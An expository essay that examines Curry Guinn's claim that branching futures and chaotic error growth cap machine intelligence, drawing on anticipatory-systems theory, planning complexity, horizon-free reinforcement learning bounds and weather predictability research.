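# The combinatorial explosion of possible futures, and foresight as a measure of general intelligence

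## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Foresight is the ability to work out what may happen later and to act on it now. It gets harder the further ahead one looks, because each event can turn out in several ways, each of which can lead to several more, so the number of possible futures multiplies at every step. Computer scientists call this a combinatorial explosion, and it is a common problem in programs that play chess or plan routes. Some authors argue that if intelligence is foresight, and there are too many possible futures for any computer to work through, then there is a limit to how intelligent anything can be.

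Curry Guinn states this view most directly in *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a six-page conference paper. Guinn argues against the singularity hypothesis, which holds that a machine more intelligent than people would design a still more intelligent one, and so on, until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. One forecast Guinn quotes, from CNBC in 2018, is that machines will become billions of times smarter than humans.

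### Guinn's argument

Drawing on a 2015 psychology article by Hommel, Guinn starts from the premise that cognition exists to help an animal survive, mostly by preparing it for what is about to happen. Guinn concludes that one agent is more intelligent than another if it better predicts the future, better anticipates how its own possible actions would change that future, and selects the actions more likely to reach its goals.

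Guinn then assumes, as the optimists do, that Moore's law continues to hold, perhaps at a slower rate. This is the observation that computer capacity doubles every year and a half to two years. Guinn still sees two obstacles. The first is chaos. In many systems, such as the weather, a tiny error in measuring the present grows until the forecast is worthless, so enormously finer measurement extends the useful forecast only a little. The second is branching, which Guinn studies in chess, where searching many more positions changes the choice of move less and less often. Guinn adds briefly that neural networks do not overcome these obstacles, because their performance levels off with more training.

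A quantity grows exponentially when every step multiplies it by the same factor, as in 4, 16, 64, 256. Its logarithm goes up by a fixed amount at each step. If foresight is proportional to the logarithm of computing power, each tenfold increase in power therefore adds the same number of steps of foresight.

Guinn concludes that machines with many times our memory and speed may have an intelligence "only be marginally better than human ability", where intelligence means the ability to predict and plan. The paper also concedes that small margins can matter a good deal. A trading program that predicts prices five seconds further ahead than its rivals can dominate a market, and a machine accountant that finds 3% more in tax savings will get the job. (Guinn offers these as illustrations, without measurements.)

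### Three claims run together

It is easy to accept or reject that argument in one lump. It contains three claims:

- Foresight measures intelligence.
- Foresight has a limit, because futures multiply and errors grow.
- Far more computing power therefore yields little more intelligence.

Each of these can be true without the others. In a predictable world, with few branching points and no chaos, foresight could measure intelligence as well as it could in ours. But computers there would predict further and further ahead as they got faster, so by Guinn's definition they would keep getting more intelligent.

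Foresight could also have a hard limit while intelligence consisted in something else, such as proving theorems or understanding a sentence. The limit would then be a fact about the weather and the stock market, with no bearing on minds. In *Anticipatory Artificial Intelligence*, an introductory survey, Rovatsos mentions AI researchers who champion purely reactive systems and claim that a machine can achieve intelligence without an explicit predictive model of the world.

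The conclusion about computing power could also be true for reasons that have nothing to do with the future. Guinn's remark on neural networks is a case in point. If learning levels off however much data and hardware one adds, then extra computing buys little extra intelligence whether futures multiply or not. (Whether it does level off is a separate empirical matter.)

The two premises are also not enough to establish the conclusion. If people are far below the limit, a machine has plenty of room to overtake them. The conclusion depends too on how much more intelligent a given gain in foresight makes an agent. Guinn's definition doesn't specify whether an agent that can predict ten days ahead is twice as intelligent as one that can predict five, slightly more intelligent or a hundred times more. Guinn notices a version of this problem in chess, asking whether a player who beats another every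 time is twice as good or a million times as good.

### What counts as anticipation

Guinn's definition uses the word "anticipate" without explaining it. The best-known explanation comes from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who wrote *Anticipatory Systems* in 1979 and first published it in 1985. The second edition (2012) defines an anticipatory system as one that contains a predictive model of itself, its environment or both, and that changes its present state according to what the model predicts for a later time. The model causes the behaviour, and its prediction is one of its own present states, so nothing travels backwards in time. The model must run faster than the thing it models, because a prediction of the temperature at noon is useless if it arrives at one o'clock.

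A plain thermostat falls outside this definition. It is a feedback controller, which compares the temperature of the room with the setting and turns on the heating when the room is too cold. Poli (2009), in *The Many Aspects of Anticipation*, explains that an error signal drives such a device, so it acts only after something has gone wrong, and if the surroundings change too fast it ends up chasing fluctuations. A thermostat with a weather forecast and a model of how quickly the house cools would be anticipatory if it lit the boiler at five in the morning because the model predicted a cold kitchen at seven. Mihai Nadin's introduction to Rosen's second edition quotes an early reviewer, Minch, who distinguished reactive control, which corrects an existing deviation, from anticipatory control, which prevents a predicted one.

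A chess program also qualifies. Its model consists of the rules of the game and some way of rating positions. It runs that model forward faster than the game unfolds and picks its move by the result. Rovatsos describes AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, in these terms. AlphaGo rates a move by the estimated quality of the positions likely to follow, and it bases those estimates on 30 million positions from human games and millions of games against itself.

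Some definitions of anticipation would exclude the chess program. Soto-Astorga and Letelier argue in *Anticipation and Structural Coupling* that current AI systems, including the large language models behind chatbots, are reactive in Rosen's sense. One of their conditions for anticipation is that the model must preserve something about the system that contains it, such as its organisation. The chess program seems to fail this condition, since losing a game does not damage it, but it meets the others: it has a model of something else, its present state stands for a future one, and its actions follow from its predictions. Poli has a different strict requirement, that an anticipatory system contain self-referential loops that no algorithm can fully model.

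If the definition includes either requirement, present computers may not anticipate anything, and asking how much further ahead a faster one could look would be pointless. The looser definition, a predictive model plus action on its predictions, is more useful for judging Guinn's claim, because having a life to preserve makes no difference to how many moves ahead a program can calculate.

An opposite objection is that even the loose definition demands too much. In *The Role of Anticipation in Cognition*, Riegler points to animals that behave in anticipatory ways although nobody would credit them with internal models of themselves, and he attributes the behaviour to how their parts fit together. Judith Rosen, Robert Rosen's daughter, describes a similar case in plants in her preface to *Anticipatory Systems*. Native plants in western New York start to go dormant in mid to late August in response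 to cues such as changing day length, while potted tropical perennials nearby keep flowering until the first freeze kills them. She counts the native plants' inherited response as a model, though Riegler might call it a product of structure. On either reading, the plant prepares for a frost weeks away without comparing possible futures. This matters for Guinn's claim because it shows that how far ahead an agent's behaviour reaches is separate from how much the agent computes.

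An anticipatory system can also be wrong. Robert Rosen meant to study behaviour that rests on a model, whether or not the model is good. Judith Rosen (2022), in *Robert Rosen's Anticipatory Systems Theory*, gives the example of satellite navigation. After a rockslide destroys a mountain road, the device keeps directing drivers to it until someone updates the map. Robert Rosen's definition therefore identifies a kind of system, but Guinn needs a quantity that one agent can have more of than another, and the definition alone does not supply one.

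Anticipation goes further than forecasting because it includes acting on the forecast. A weather service that predicts rain has made a forecast even if nobody acts on it, while a person who reads the forecast and picks up an umbrella anticipates. Poli makes much the same distinction, between looking into the future and letting what one sees there affect present behaviour. Planning is a kind of anticipation in which the agent compares several courses of action before committing to one. The chess program does this, but the improved thermostat may simply follow one fixed rule (light the boiler when the model predicts a cold kitchen), in which case it anticipates without planning.

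Having a distant goal is different again, as a person saving for retirement shows. At thirty she sets up a monthly payment towards a date 35 years off. She cannot forecast share prices, tax law or her own health at sixty-five, and she does not try. She relies on a few coarse expectations: she will probably be alive, she will probably earn less, and savings will still buy something. Her goal lies decades away, while her detailed predictions hardly reach next year. Anyone who measured her foresight by the remoteness of her goals would get a wildly inflated figure. (A child who wants to be an astronaut has a more distant goal than any chess program.)

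### The vocabulary, on a walk to work

The remaining terms come from decision theory and artificial intelligence, and this example of a small decision illustrates them. A woman stands at her front door at eight in the morning. Her office is a half-hour walk away. It is dry now, but it may rain later.

She is the *agent*, which means anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them. An *action* is anything she can choose to do at a given moment. At the door she can take the umbrella or leave it, and every ten minutes after that she can keep walking or wait for a bus. A *state* is a description of the world at one moment that is detailed enough to give the odds of what follows each action. Hers might include the time, her position, the weather and whether she has the umbrella, but not the colour of the bus. Someone has to decide what to leave out. Rovatsos gives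 the example of a hotel safe that is either locked, unlocked or sounding its alarm, a description that ignores whether there is any money inside. Each added yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so including the money would turn these three states into six.

At each ten-minute step on the road, she has two possible actions and the weather can be wet or dry, so there are four ways for things to continue. The number of possible continuations at each step is called the *branching factor*. It includes both her choices and events outside her control. Over the three steps of the walk, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible courses. If a computer that examined every course became a thousand times faster, it could look only about five steps further ahead, because five more steps multiply the number of courses by 1,024.

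Her *planning horizon* is the number of steps ahead that she considers when she chooses, and it can change what she does. Suppose she gains 10 points (usually called *reward*) for arriving, loses 3 for getting soaked and loses 0.5 for carrying the umbrella. She plans to walk all the way, the first ten minutes will certainly be dry, and the chance of rain after that is 30%. With a planning horizon of one step, she counts only the dry ten minutes, when carrying the umbrella would lose her points and gain her nothing, so she leaves it at home. With a horizon of three steps, she also counts the possible soaking. Without the umbrella, she would lose an average of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 points to rain, which is more than the 0.5 she would lose by carrying it, so she takes it.

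A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation. Hers could be to take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one in six, and then walk whether or not it rains. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onward under a given policy. At the front door this morning, the value is 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 under her policy and 10 − 0.9 = 9.1 under a policy of walking without the umbrella. The break-even chance of rain is 0.5 / 3, or one in six. Once she has worked this out, she can just check the forecast on later mornings instead of thinking three steps ahead, as long as the costs stay the same.

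She can lengthen her planning horizon with more effort. The *forecast horizon*, by contrast, is the time after which a forecast is no better than long-run averages. Beyond it, the best anyone can tell her is how often it rains at that time of year.

### The order of judgement

With these terms defined, the parts of Guinn's claim can be examined in order. The first is the number of possible futures, which we need to know to judge how much a bigger computer would help. The second is prediction, because chaos may rule out foresight even when a computer has enough power to search the futures. The third is how an agent selects information and narrows its search. It need not attend to every fact or search every branch, so these methods determine how many of the possible futures it has to consider. That in turn affects how long a planning horizon is worth having. Only after these steps is there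 something definite to measure, and limited intelligence can't be inferred from limited foresight until that measurement is made.

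## Counting the possible futures

The number of futures an agent faces depends on what is counted. People usually count action sequences. An agent that can do A different things at each of T steps has Aᵀ possible sequences, and this exponential growth is why branching worries Guinn. But two sequences can leave the world in the same state, and an agent deciding what to do next gains nothing by considering them separately.

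### A walk on squared paper

An agent on an infinite square grid moves one square north, south, east or west at each step. Over 20 steps it can follow 4²⁰ different sequences of moves, or about 1.1 trillion, but it can finish on only 441 different squares.

To see why, we can label each square by how far east and how far north of the start it lies. Every move changes both the sum and the difference of those two numbers by one, up or down. After 20 moves, the sum and the difference each have 21 possible values (−20, −18 and so on up to 20). The four moves allow every pairing, so the agent can end on any of 21 × 21 = 441 squares. On average, 2.5 billion sequences end on each square, but about 34 billion sequences return the agent to the start.

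Suppose each square carries a prize, the agent knows all the prizes, and it keeps the one on the square where it finishes. Checking every sequence would mean checking 1.1 trillion. Backward induction, the core of the method that Richard Bellman named dynamic programming, starts from the end instead:

1. Write the prize on each of the 441 squares where the walk can end.
2. Go back one step. With one move left, the agent can be on any of 20² = 400 squares. For each of them, look at the four neighbours, write down the largest prize among them and note which move leads there. A square whose neighbours hold 3, 7, 0 and 5 gets a 7.
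3. Go back another step, to the 19² = 361 squares where the agent can be with two moves left. Do the same again, using the numbers from the previous round in place of prizes.
4. Carry on until only the starting square remains. Its number is the best prize the agent can reach, and the noted moves lead to it.

Each square requires four evaluations, one per move, so the total is 4 × (1² + 2² + … + 20²) = 4 × 2,870 = 11,480. The number of sequences is about 96 million times larger. The answer is still exact because a state, by definition, includes everything that affects what can follow. Two agents on the same square with the same number of moves left have the same prospects however they got there, so one calculation covers both.

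The method also works when outcomes depend on chance and rewards arrive along the way. Its general form is a pair of formulas called the Bellman equations. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives them for a problem with a fixed number of steps. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the average value of the states that may follow, weighted by their probabilities. The value of a state under the best policy is the value of its best action, or zero once no steps remain. If a gust of wind sent the agent to a random neighbouring square one time in ten, the method would still need 11,480 evaluations, each with a little more arithmetic.

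The third count is of deterministic policies, which name a move for each of the 2,870 combinations of square and time in this walk. There are 4²⁸⁷⁰ of them. That is far more than the number of sequences, but the problem is still easy to solve because backward induction chooses the move for each combination separately.

| What one counts | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Action sequences | 1.1 trillion | 1.2 trillion trillion |
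| Squares at the end | 441 | 1,681 |
| Evaluations in backward induction | 11,480 | 88,560 |
| Policies that leave nothing to chance | a number with 1,728 digits | a number with 13,330 digits |

How much further a faster computer lets an agent plan depends on the agent's method. With a thousand times the power, an agent that checks every sequence gains only about five steps, as on the walk to work. An agent that uses backward induction can extend its planning horizon from 20 steps to a little over 200. Guinn's picture, in which foresight grows with the logarithm of computing power, fits the first agent. The second agent's horizon grows much faster, roughly with the cube root of its power.

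The grid is an easy case because it has few states. If 20 of the squares hold coins that the agent can each pick up once, the state has to include which coins are gone as well as the agent's position. There can be up to 2²⁰, or about a million, patterns of missing coins for every square. Backward induction still works, but the number of states now grows exponentially with the number of coins, as the number of sequences does with their length. Bellman called this kind of growth in states the curse of dimensionality.

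### When the agent cannot see the state

Hidden information also brings back the combinatorial explosion, even when there are few states. For example, a doctor might choose between two treatments each week for five weeks. The patient's true condition is either good or bad, and it changes from week to week, partly in response to the treatment. The doctor sees only a positive or negative test result, which is sometimes wrong.

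If she had to fix all five treatments in advance, she would have 2⁵ = 32 sequences to compare. But she can respond to the results, so her policy has one decision in the first week, two in the second (one for each possible result), then four, eight and sixteen. That makes a tree with 31 decision points and two options at each, so there are 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion, policies. Over ten weeks, the tree has 1,023 decision points, and the number of policies has 308 digits.

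As on the grid, the number of policies overstates the work, because the doctor can still reason backwards, using her record of past treatments and results as the state. Over the five decisions there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 possible records, which require 682 evaluations. On the grid, billions of paths to one square merge into a single state, but two different medical records generally imply different odds about the patient's condition, so she has to keep them separate. Although the patient is only ever in one of two conditions, the number of possible records quadruples every week, and over 20 decisions there are about 367 billion in total.

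### What complexity theory adds

To study whether a cleverer method could avoid this growth, complexity theory sorts problems by how the work of solving them grows with the length of their description. A problem is in the class P if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube. It is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, though finding one may take much longer. It is in PSPACE if the memory needed to solve it stays within such a limit, however long the computation takes. A problem is complete for a class if it is one of the hardest in the class, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

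Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis applied these classes to decisions under uncertainty in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987). A Markov decision process is a problem like the windy grid, with states, actions, rewards and fixed odds for what follows each action. They proved that finding the best policy is P-complete when the agent sees the state. The problem is in P because fast methods such as backward induction solve it. Because it is also P-complete, splitting the work among many processors most likely can't speed it up enormously, though it can if nothing is left to chance. This limit on what more hardware can do comes from steps that depend on the results of earlier ones, not from the number of futures.

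They showed that the problem is NP-complete when the agent observes nothing. Such an agent can only commit to a sequence of actions, and anyone can check a given sequence by calculating the probabilities step by step. When the agent sees part of the state, as the doctor does, the problem is PSPACE-complete. They also showed that, even with unlimited time to compute beforehand, such an agent most likely could not carry out the best policy efficiently once it had to act.

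Settling for less than the best policy helps less than one might hope. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, showed that for several versions of the partly observed problem, fast algorithms can't guarantee a result within a fixed factor, or a fixed amount, of the best. For some versions, this depends on the usual conjecture that the harder classes really are harder. Looking only for policies with a short description helps a little. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that this restriction puts the problem in a class that researchers believe is easier than PSPACE, though still far too hard for fast algorithms.

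When the agent sees the state, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's result holds whether or not the number of steps is limited, but their results for hidden information assume a limit. As *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* notes, Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that without this limit, whether a good enough policy exists is undecidable for agents that see nothing or only part of the state. This means that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs. With a limit, brute force can eventually check every plan because the list is finite, but without one, a search that has found nothing may never rule out a longer plan that works.

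Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied a different source of difficulty, the one the coins introduced. STRIPS, an early planning system from the Stanford Research Institute, describes the world as a list of true-or-false conditions. Each action has preconditions that must hold before the agent can take it and postconditions that it brings about. The agent knows everything, and nothing happens by chance. Even so, Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. This is because n conditions describe 2ⁿ states. Backward induction is fast relative to the number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the length of the description.

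The plans can be exponentially long too. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving a stack of 20 discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, takes 1,048,575 moves. Bylander argues that a computer can test whether even such long plans exist with modest memory, by repeatedly halving the problem. To test whether a plan of up to a million steps leads from X to Y, the computer tries every possible halfway state Z and checks whether plans of up to half a million steps lead from X to Z and from Z to Y. After about 20 rounds of halving, each check covers a single action. The computer holds only about 20 halfway states in memory at a time, although the whole test could take longer than anyone could wait.

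Bylander also looked for restrictions that would make planning easy, and found that they have to be severe. Limiting each action to two preconditions and two postconditions doesn't help. Planning does fall into P if actions require only that conditions be true, never false, and each action changes just one condition. A slightly modified version of stacking blocks on a table fits this description, since an agent can always take every tower apart and then build the ones it wants. (Finding the shortest plan is still intractable there.)

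These proofs concern the worst case. A problem type can be PSPACE-complete even if most examples met in practice are easy, and the Tower of Hanoi has a simple recipe despite its million moves. Guinn takes the explosion to limit intelligence. Bylander, who opens by remarking that "no intelligent creature has the time to perform intractable computations", concludes instead that intractable theories can't explain intelligence, but allows that approximate methods may solve most cases. Bylander's inference is safer, because the proofs rule out a fast method that always works but don't establish how well an agent can do without one.

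### When only one sequence pays

So far the agent has known the rules and only had to calculate. An agent that has to discover the rules by trial and error can be much worse off. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves how much worse off for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. The theorem covers worlds where the same actions always have the same results.

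The worst such world is a combination lock with 20 wheels, each with four settings. Only one combination opens it, and a failed attempt rules out only the combination tried. If someone picks the combination at random, all the remaining ones are equally likely after each failure, whatever order the learner tries them in. The learner therefore has to try about half of all combinations to have an even chance of success. For any learning algorithm, some lock must be at least as bad as this average, so no algorithm can do better on all of them. To be certain of the combination, a learner may have to try all but one.

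Laidlaw and colleagues count the steps needed for an even chance of finding the best policy. Trying half the sequences in random order takes at most T × Aᵀ/2 steps (rounding up where Aᵀ is odd), and every algorithm needs almost exactly that many in some world. For the 20-wheel lock, that's 550 billion attempts, or 11 trillion steps.

But a learner on the grid is not limited by this bound. For worlds without chance, Laidlaw and colleagues cite an older algorithm, R-MAX, which seeks out whatever it has not yet tried and needs at most S × A × T steps, where S is the number of states. The agent can reach 841 squares within 20 moves, so the limit is 841 × 4 × 20 = 67,280 steps. The lock has the same number of actions and steps, but each partly entered combination is a separate state. That makes about 1.5 trillion states, so the R-MAX limit for the lock is too large to be useful.

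Few real tasks give as little feedback as a combination lock. Laidlaw and colleagues measure how much easier a problem is than this worst case, using a quantity they call the effective horizon.

### Long horizons with few states

If states matter more than sequences, a long horizon by itself should not make a problem much harder to learn. In *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) proved that the number of episodes a learner needs (an episode is one run from start to finish) grows no faster than a power of the horizon's logarithm. By their formula, going from a thousand steps to a million raises that number at most eightfold. Their result disproved Jiang and Agarwal's 2018 conjecture that the number must grow at least in proportion to the horizon.

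For this to hold, the states and actions must be few, because the formula also contains roughly the fifth power of the number of states. The probabilities of each action's outcomes must stay the same from step to step. Rewards can't be negative and must total at most 1 per episode. The learner succeeds if it comes within a chosen margin of the best total reward.

The proof combines two ideas, the first of which is a finite list of candidate policies. Wang and colleagues take every decision process with the given numbers of states and actions, round its probabilities and rewards to a fine scale, and list the best policy for each rounded process. One of these policies must be nearly best for the real process. The list is enormous, but the logarithm of its length grows only with the logarithm of the horizon.

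The second idea is to reuse experience. Each time the learner takes an action in a state, it records the outcome. To test another policy that takes the same action in that state, it can replay the recorded outcome instead of running a new episode. The number of episodes therefore depends on the logarithm of the list's length. Reuse doesn't help with a lock, because attempts that differ in the first wheel share no states after that.

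The scaling of rewards makes the result look stronger than it is. In a task that gives one point per step, a margin of 1% of the maximum allows the learner to lose 10 points over a thousand steps and 10,000 over a million. The theorem also limits the number of episodes, which get longer as the horizon does, and sets no comparable limit on computation. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2022) describes Wang and colleagues' algorithm as computationally inefficient.

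Li and colleagues removed even the logarithm in 2021, but their method needed a number of episodes that grew exponentially with the number of states. Zhang and colleagues gave the first such algorithm that also has a reasonable running time. They measure its performance by regret, the total reward a learner loses over K episodes compared with one that follows the best policy throughout. Their limit on regret doesn't depend on the horizon, but it grows with the square root of K and with the square root of the ninth power of the number of states. *Horizon-Free Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2024) extends horizon-free guarantees to problems with any number of states, as long as a modest number of features describes them.

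The newest result, by Zhou and colleagues in July 2026, limits regret to about √(SAK) + S⁸A³, ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term matches the smallest regret that any algorithm can guarantee on one-step problems. Over enough episodes, a learner therefore accumulates about as much regret on a billion-step task as on a one-step task.

One of their steps helps to explain how the horizon can drop out. Since rewards are never negative, the best total an agent can expect from a given state never rises as time runs out. Take a table of these values for ten states, and round each one down to the nearest hundredth. As the steps tick away, entries in the table can only go down, and the ten of them can go down at most 1,000 times between them. So there are at most 1,001 different tables, whether the horizon is a thousand steps or a billion. (The full proof needs a subtler kind of rounding.)

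"Enough episodes" can mean billions, however. With ten states and four actions, the second term in the limit is 6.4 billion. Regret can't exceed 1 per episode anyway, so the guarantee adds nothing until the learner has been through more than 6.4 billion episodes. A learner may do far better in practice than Zhou and colleagues can prove.

The requirement that the odds stay the same from step to step matters more for judging Guinn's claim. If they can change, the regret again includes a factor of the square root of the horizon. Zhang and colleagues explain that this is unavoidable because the agent then has something new to learn at every step. An agent can plan far ahead with little experience if the world's rules don't change and it can describe that world with few states.

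### The size of a game tree

The number of possible games of chess or Go measures how long it would take to play out every game. A better method may need far less work, so the number is not evidence that the game is hard, though people often quote it as if it were.

A game can have a vast number of possible futures and still be easy to solve. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of 100, and whoever takes the last match wins. The game can go in more than 10²⁶ ways, but the pile can have only 101 sizes, so backward induction solves the game in fewer than 300 evaluations. With one, two or three matches left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With four left, every move leaves the opponent a winning pile, so the player to move loses. The pattern repeats every four matches, so a player who leaves the opponent a multiple of four whenever possible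 plays perfectly without looking ahead.

Video games show the same gap between sequences and states. Laidlaw and colleagues listed every state in 155 benchmark problems, most of them levels or stretches of video games, with 3 to 18 actions and horizons of 10 to 200 steps. Even three actions over 200 steps give about 10⁹⁵ sequences, while the problems have between tens and tens of millions of states. The comparison is somewhat biased toward small state counts, because the team cut some games short to keep the number of states manageable.

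In chess, as in the game of matches, different orders of moves often lead to the same position, so the number of possible games greatly overstates the number of positions. But chess still has far too many positions to list in a table, and nobody has found a simple rule for it like the multiple-of-four rule for matches. Exhaustive methods are hopeless for chess for these two reasons, regardless of the number of possible games.

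## Finding how far ahead the world can be predicted

On the squared-paper grid, backward induction works because the agent knows exactly where it is and what each move will do. Outside such puzzles, an agent has to measure where it is, and no measurement is perfect. In a chaotic system, a small measurement error grows exponentially, so the forecast eventually fails even if the forecaster knows the laws of motion and has unlimited computing power.

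### How a small error sets a horizon

Suppose the initial error is e and grows at a steady rate λ, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. After a time t, the error is e·exp(λt). The forecast is usable until the error reaches some tolerance, and solving for that moment gives

horizon = ln(tolerance / e) / λ

where ln is the natural logarithm. Making e ten times smaller adds ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to the horizon. The gain is the same whether the measurement improves from a centimetre to a millimetre or from the width of an atom to a tenth of that width. The exact tolerance matters little, since doubling it adds only 0.7/λ. If the tolerance is about as large as the quantity's normal variation, the formula gives the forecast horizon as defined for the walk to work.

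In *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, Guinn illustrates this with a one-line rule, x(t) = x(t−1)² − 1.9. Starting from 0.5, the next values are −1.65, 0.82 and −1.22, and the sequence never repeats. If x is wrong by a tiny amount e, the next value is wrong by about 2xe. An error therefore more than triples when x is −1.65 and shrinks when x is close to zero, but on average it grows.

Guinn treats x as a position in metres and each step as one second. If the starting position is wrong by one angstrom (10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the width of an atom), the forecast is off by more than 50% after 49 steps. If the measurement is a million times more precise, this happens after 74 steps. The extra precision adds 25 steps, so the error's exponential growth rate is ln(1,000,000) / 25, or about 0.55 per step. This means the error grows by about 74% at each step, and making the measurement ten times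 more precise adds a little over four steps.

We can check this rate against another of Guinn's results. Guinn takes the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, to be the finest measurement physics allows. That is 25 powers of ten below an angstrom, so the formula gives a horizon of about 153 steps, 3.1 times the horizon at one angstrom, compared with 3.14 times in Guinn's simulation.

Guinn's other example is three bodies moving under each other's gravity. Improving the precision from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻³⁵ metres extends the prediction horizon from 1,865 seconds (about half an hour) to 10,394 seconds (just under three hours). On average, each tenfold gain in precision adds less than six minutes.

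The horizon depends on λ as well as on e, and λ differs enormously from one system to another. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead, even though the Sun, Earth and Moon are also three bodies moving under gravity. Guinn therefore generalizes too far in concluding, from results like those above, that accurate predictions of events on the human scale "beyond a few minutes, hours or days" may be impossible even in theory.

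The chaos argument also concerns a different resource from computing power, because reducing e takes better instruments, or more of them, rather than a faster computer.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, works out a case where the growth rate follows from simple geometry. Three discs, each with a radius of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with gaps of at least 5 cm between them. A ball moves among them without friction and bounces off them without losing speed. A player wants to keep it bouncing between the discs as long as possible.

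To see how fast errors grow, imagine two almost identical shots travelling side by side, a tiny distance d apart:

1. The shots hit the first disc at slightly different points. Because the disc is curved, its surface faces a slightly different direction at each point. The angle between those directions is at least d divided by the radius (in radians).
2. A ball bounces off a surface as light bounces off a mirror, which doubles the difference. The two paths now separate at an angle of at least 2d / 2 cm.
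3. The balls travel at least 5 cm to the next disc. By then, the gap between them is at least 5 × 2d / 2, or 5d.

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. Twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 244 million, so an error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so if one shot hits the middle of the last disc, the other misses it. Heninger concludes that no intelligence, however great, could predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces.

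Heninger argues that quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the pinball more precisely than an atom's width. The quantum limit for an object that heavy is in fact far smaller than an atom, but this barely changes the conclusion, because placing the ball a million times more precisely would add fewer than nine predictable bounces. Heninger also leaves out errors in its speed and flaws in the discs, which would reduce how far ahead the ball's path can be predicted.

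### Why more precision may not help the weather forecast

Weather provides much better evidence than these toy systems because forecasters test their predictions every day. The idea of a two-week limit on forecasts goes back to Charney and colleagues in 1966. In an early computer model of the atmosphere, they found that errors doubled every five days.

By the formula above, a forecaster can predict any distance ahead with enough precision, although the precision needed rises steeply. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed a stricter limit. He suggested that errors in small features of the weather, such as gusts and single clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones, such as storm systems, so each improvement in precision extends the forecast by less than the one before.

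For example, suppose that an error in the largest weather systems ruins the forecast in eight days (the numbers here are invented). An error confined to systems half that size takes four days to spread to the largest ones, an error in systems half as large again takes two days to spread up one level, and so on. The forecast then fails within 16 days, however small the systems where the error starts, because 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + … never reaches 16. Some meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect, to distinguish it from the ordinary chaos of Guinn's examples.

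The meteorologists Zhang, Sun and colleagues estimated the limit in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), using two of the most detailed global models then available. They ran ensembles, or sets of forecasts from slightly different starting points, with the European forecasting centre's model, which divides the globe into 9 km squares. They also ran identical-twin experiments with an American model on a 3 km grid. Such an experiment runs the same model twice from nearly the same start, treats one run as the true weather and measures how long the other stays close to it.

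In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang and his colleagues put the limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks on average. According to Penn State, where Zhang worked, forecasts for the mid-latitudes were then reliable for nine to ten days, and new technology could add four or five more over the coming decades. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the method. *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020) puts the possible gain at five days at most, which would require a nearly perfect model and a tenth of today's error in the starting conditions.

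If errors grew at a steady rate, gaining five days from a tenfold improvement would mean that errors double every day and a half, and each further tenfold improvement would add another five days. The two-week limit therefore depends on small errors growing faster than large ones. The limit is also approximate. In other twin experiments, with models fine enough to simulate storm clouds, it was 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts cancels some of their random errors and has given some skill up to about 23 days.

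### Thirty days with a machine-learned model

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenge the two-week limit using GraphCast, a neural network that learned to forecast weather from records of 1979 to 2015 without being given the equations of physics. They ran a forecast from each of 732 starting times in 2020, compared it with what had happened, and adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error. They repeated this many times. The final adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in measuring the atmosphere.

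Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of weather forecasts, which reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every forecast. In 61 cases, they adjusted the starting conditions to fit 32 days of weather. They measured skill by correlating the forecast departures from normal conditions with the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.6 is the usual threshold for a useful forecast. For air pressure patterns about 5 km up, the correlation stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, and the forecasts still had some detectable skill at 33 days.

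Vonich and Hakim needed to know the outcome to find the right starting state, and nobody knows how to find it in advance, so these are not ordinary forecasts. They claim that such starting states exist. They argue that if small errors always ruined a forecast within two weeks, no starting state should let a model follow the real weather for a month. They suggest that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large-scale weather.

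But the adjusted starting states may also compensate for flaws in GraphCast. To test this, Vonich and Hakim gave the same states to Pangu-Weather, a neural network with a different design. The adjusted states reduced Pangu-Weather's error at four days by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted information, which explains some of the difference.

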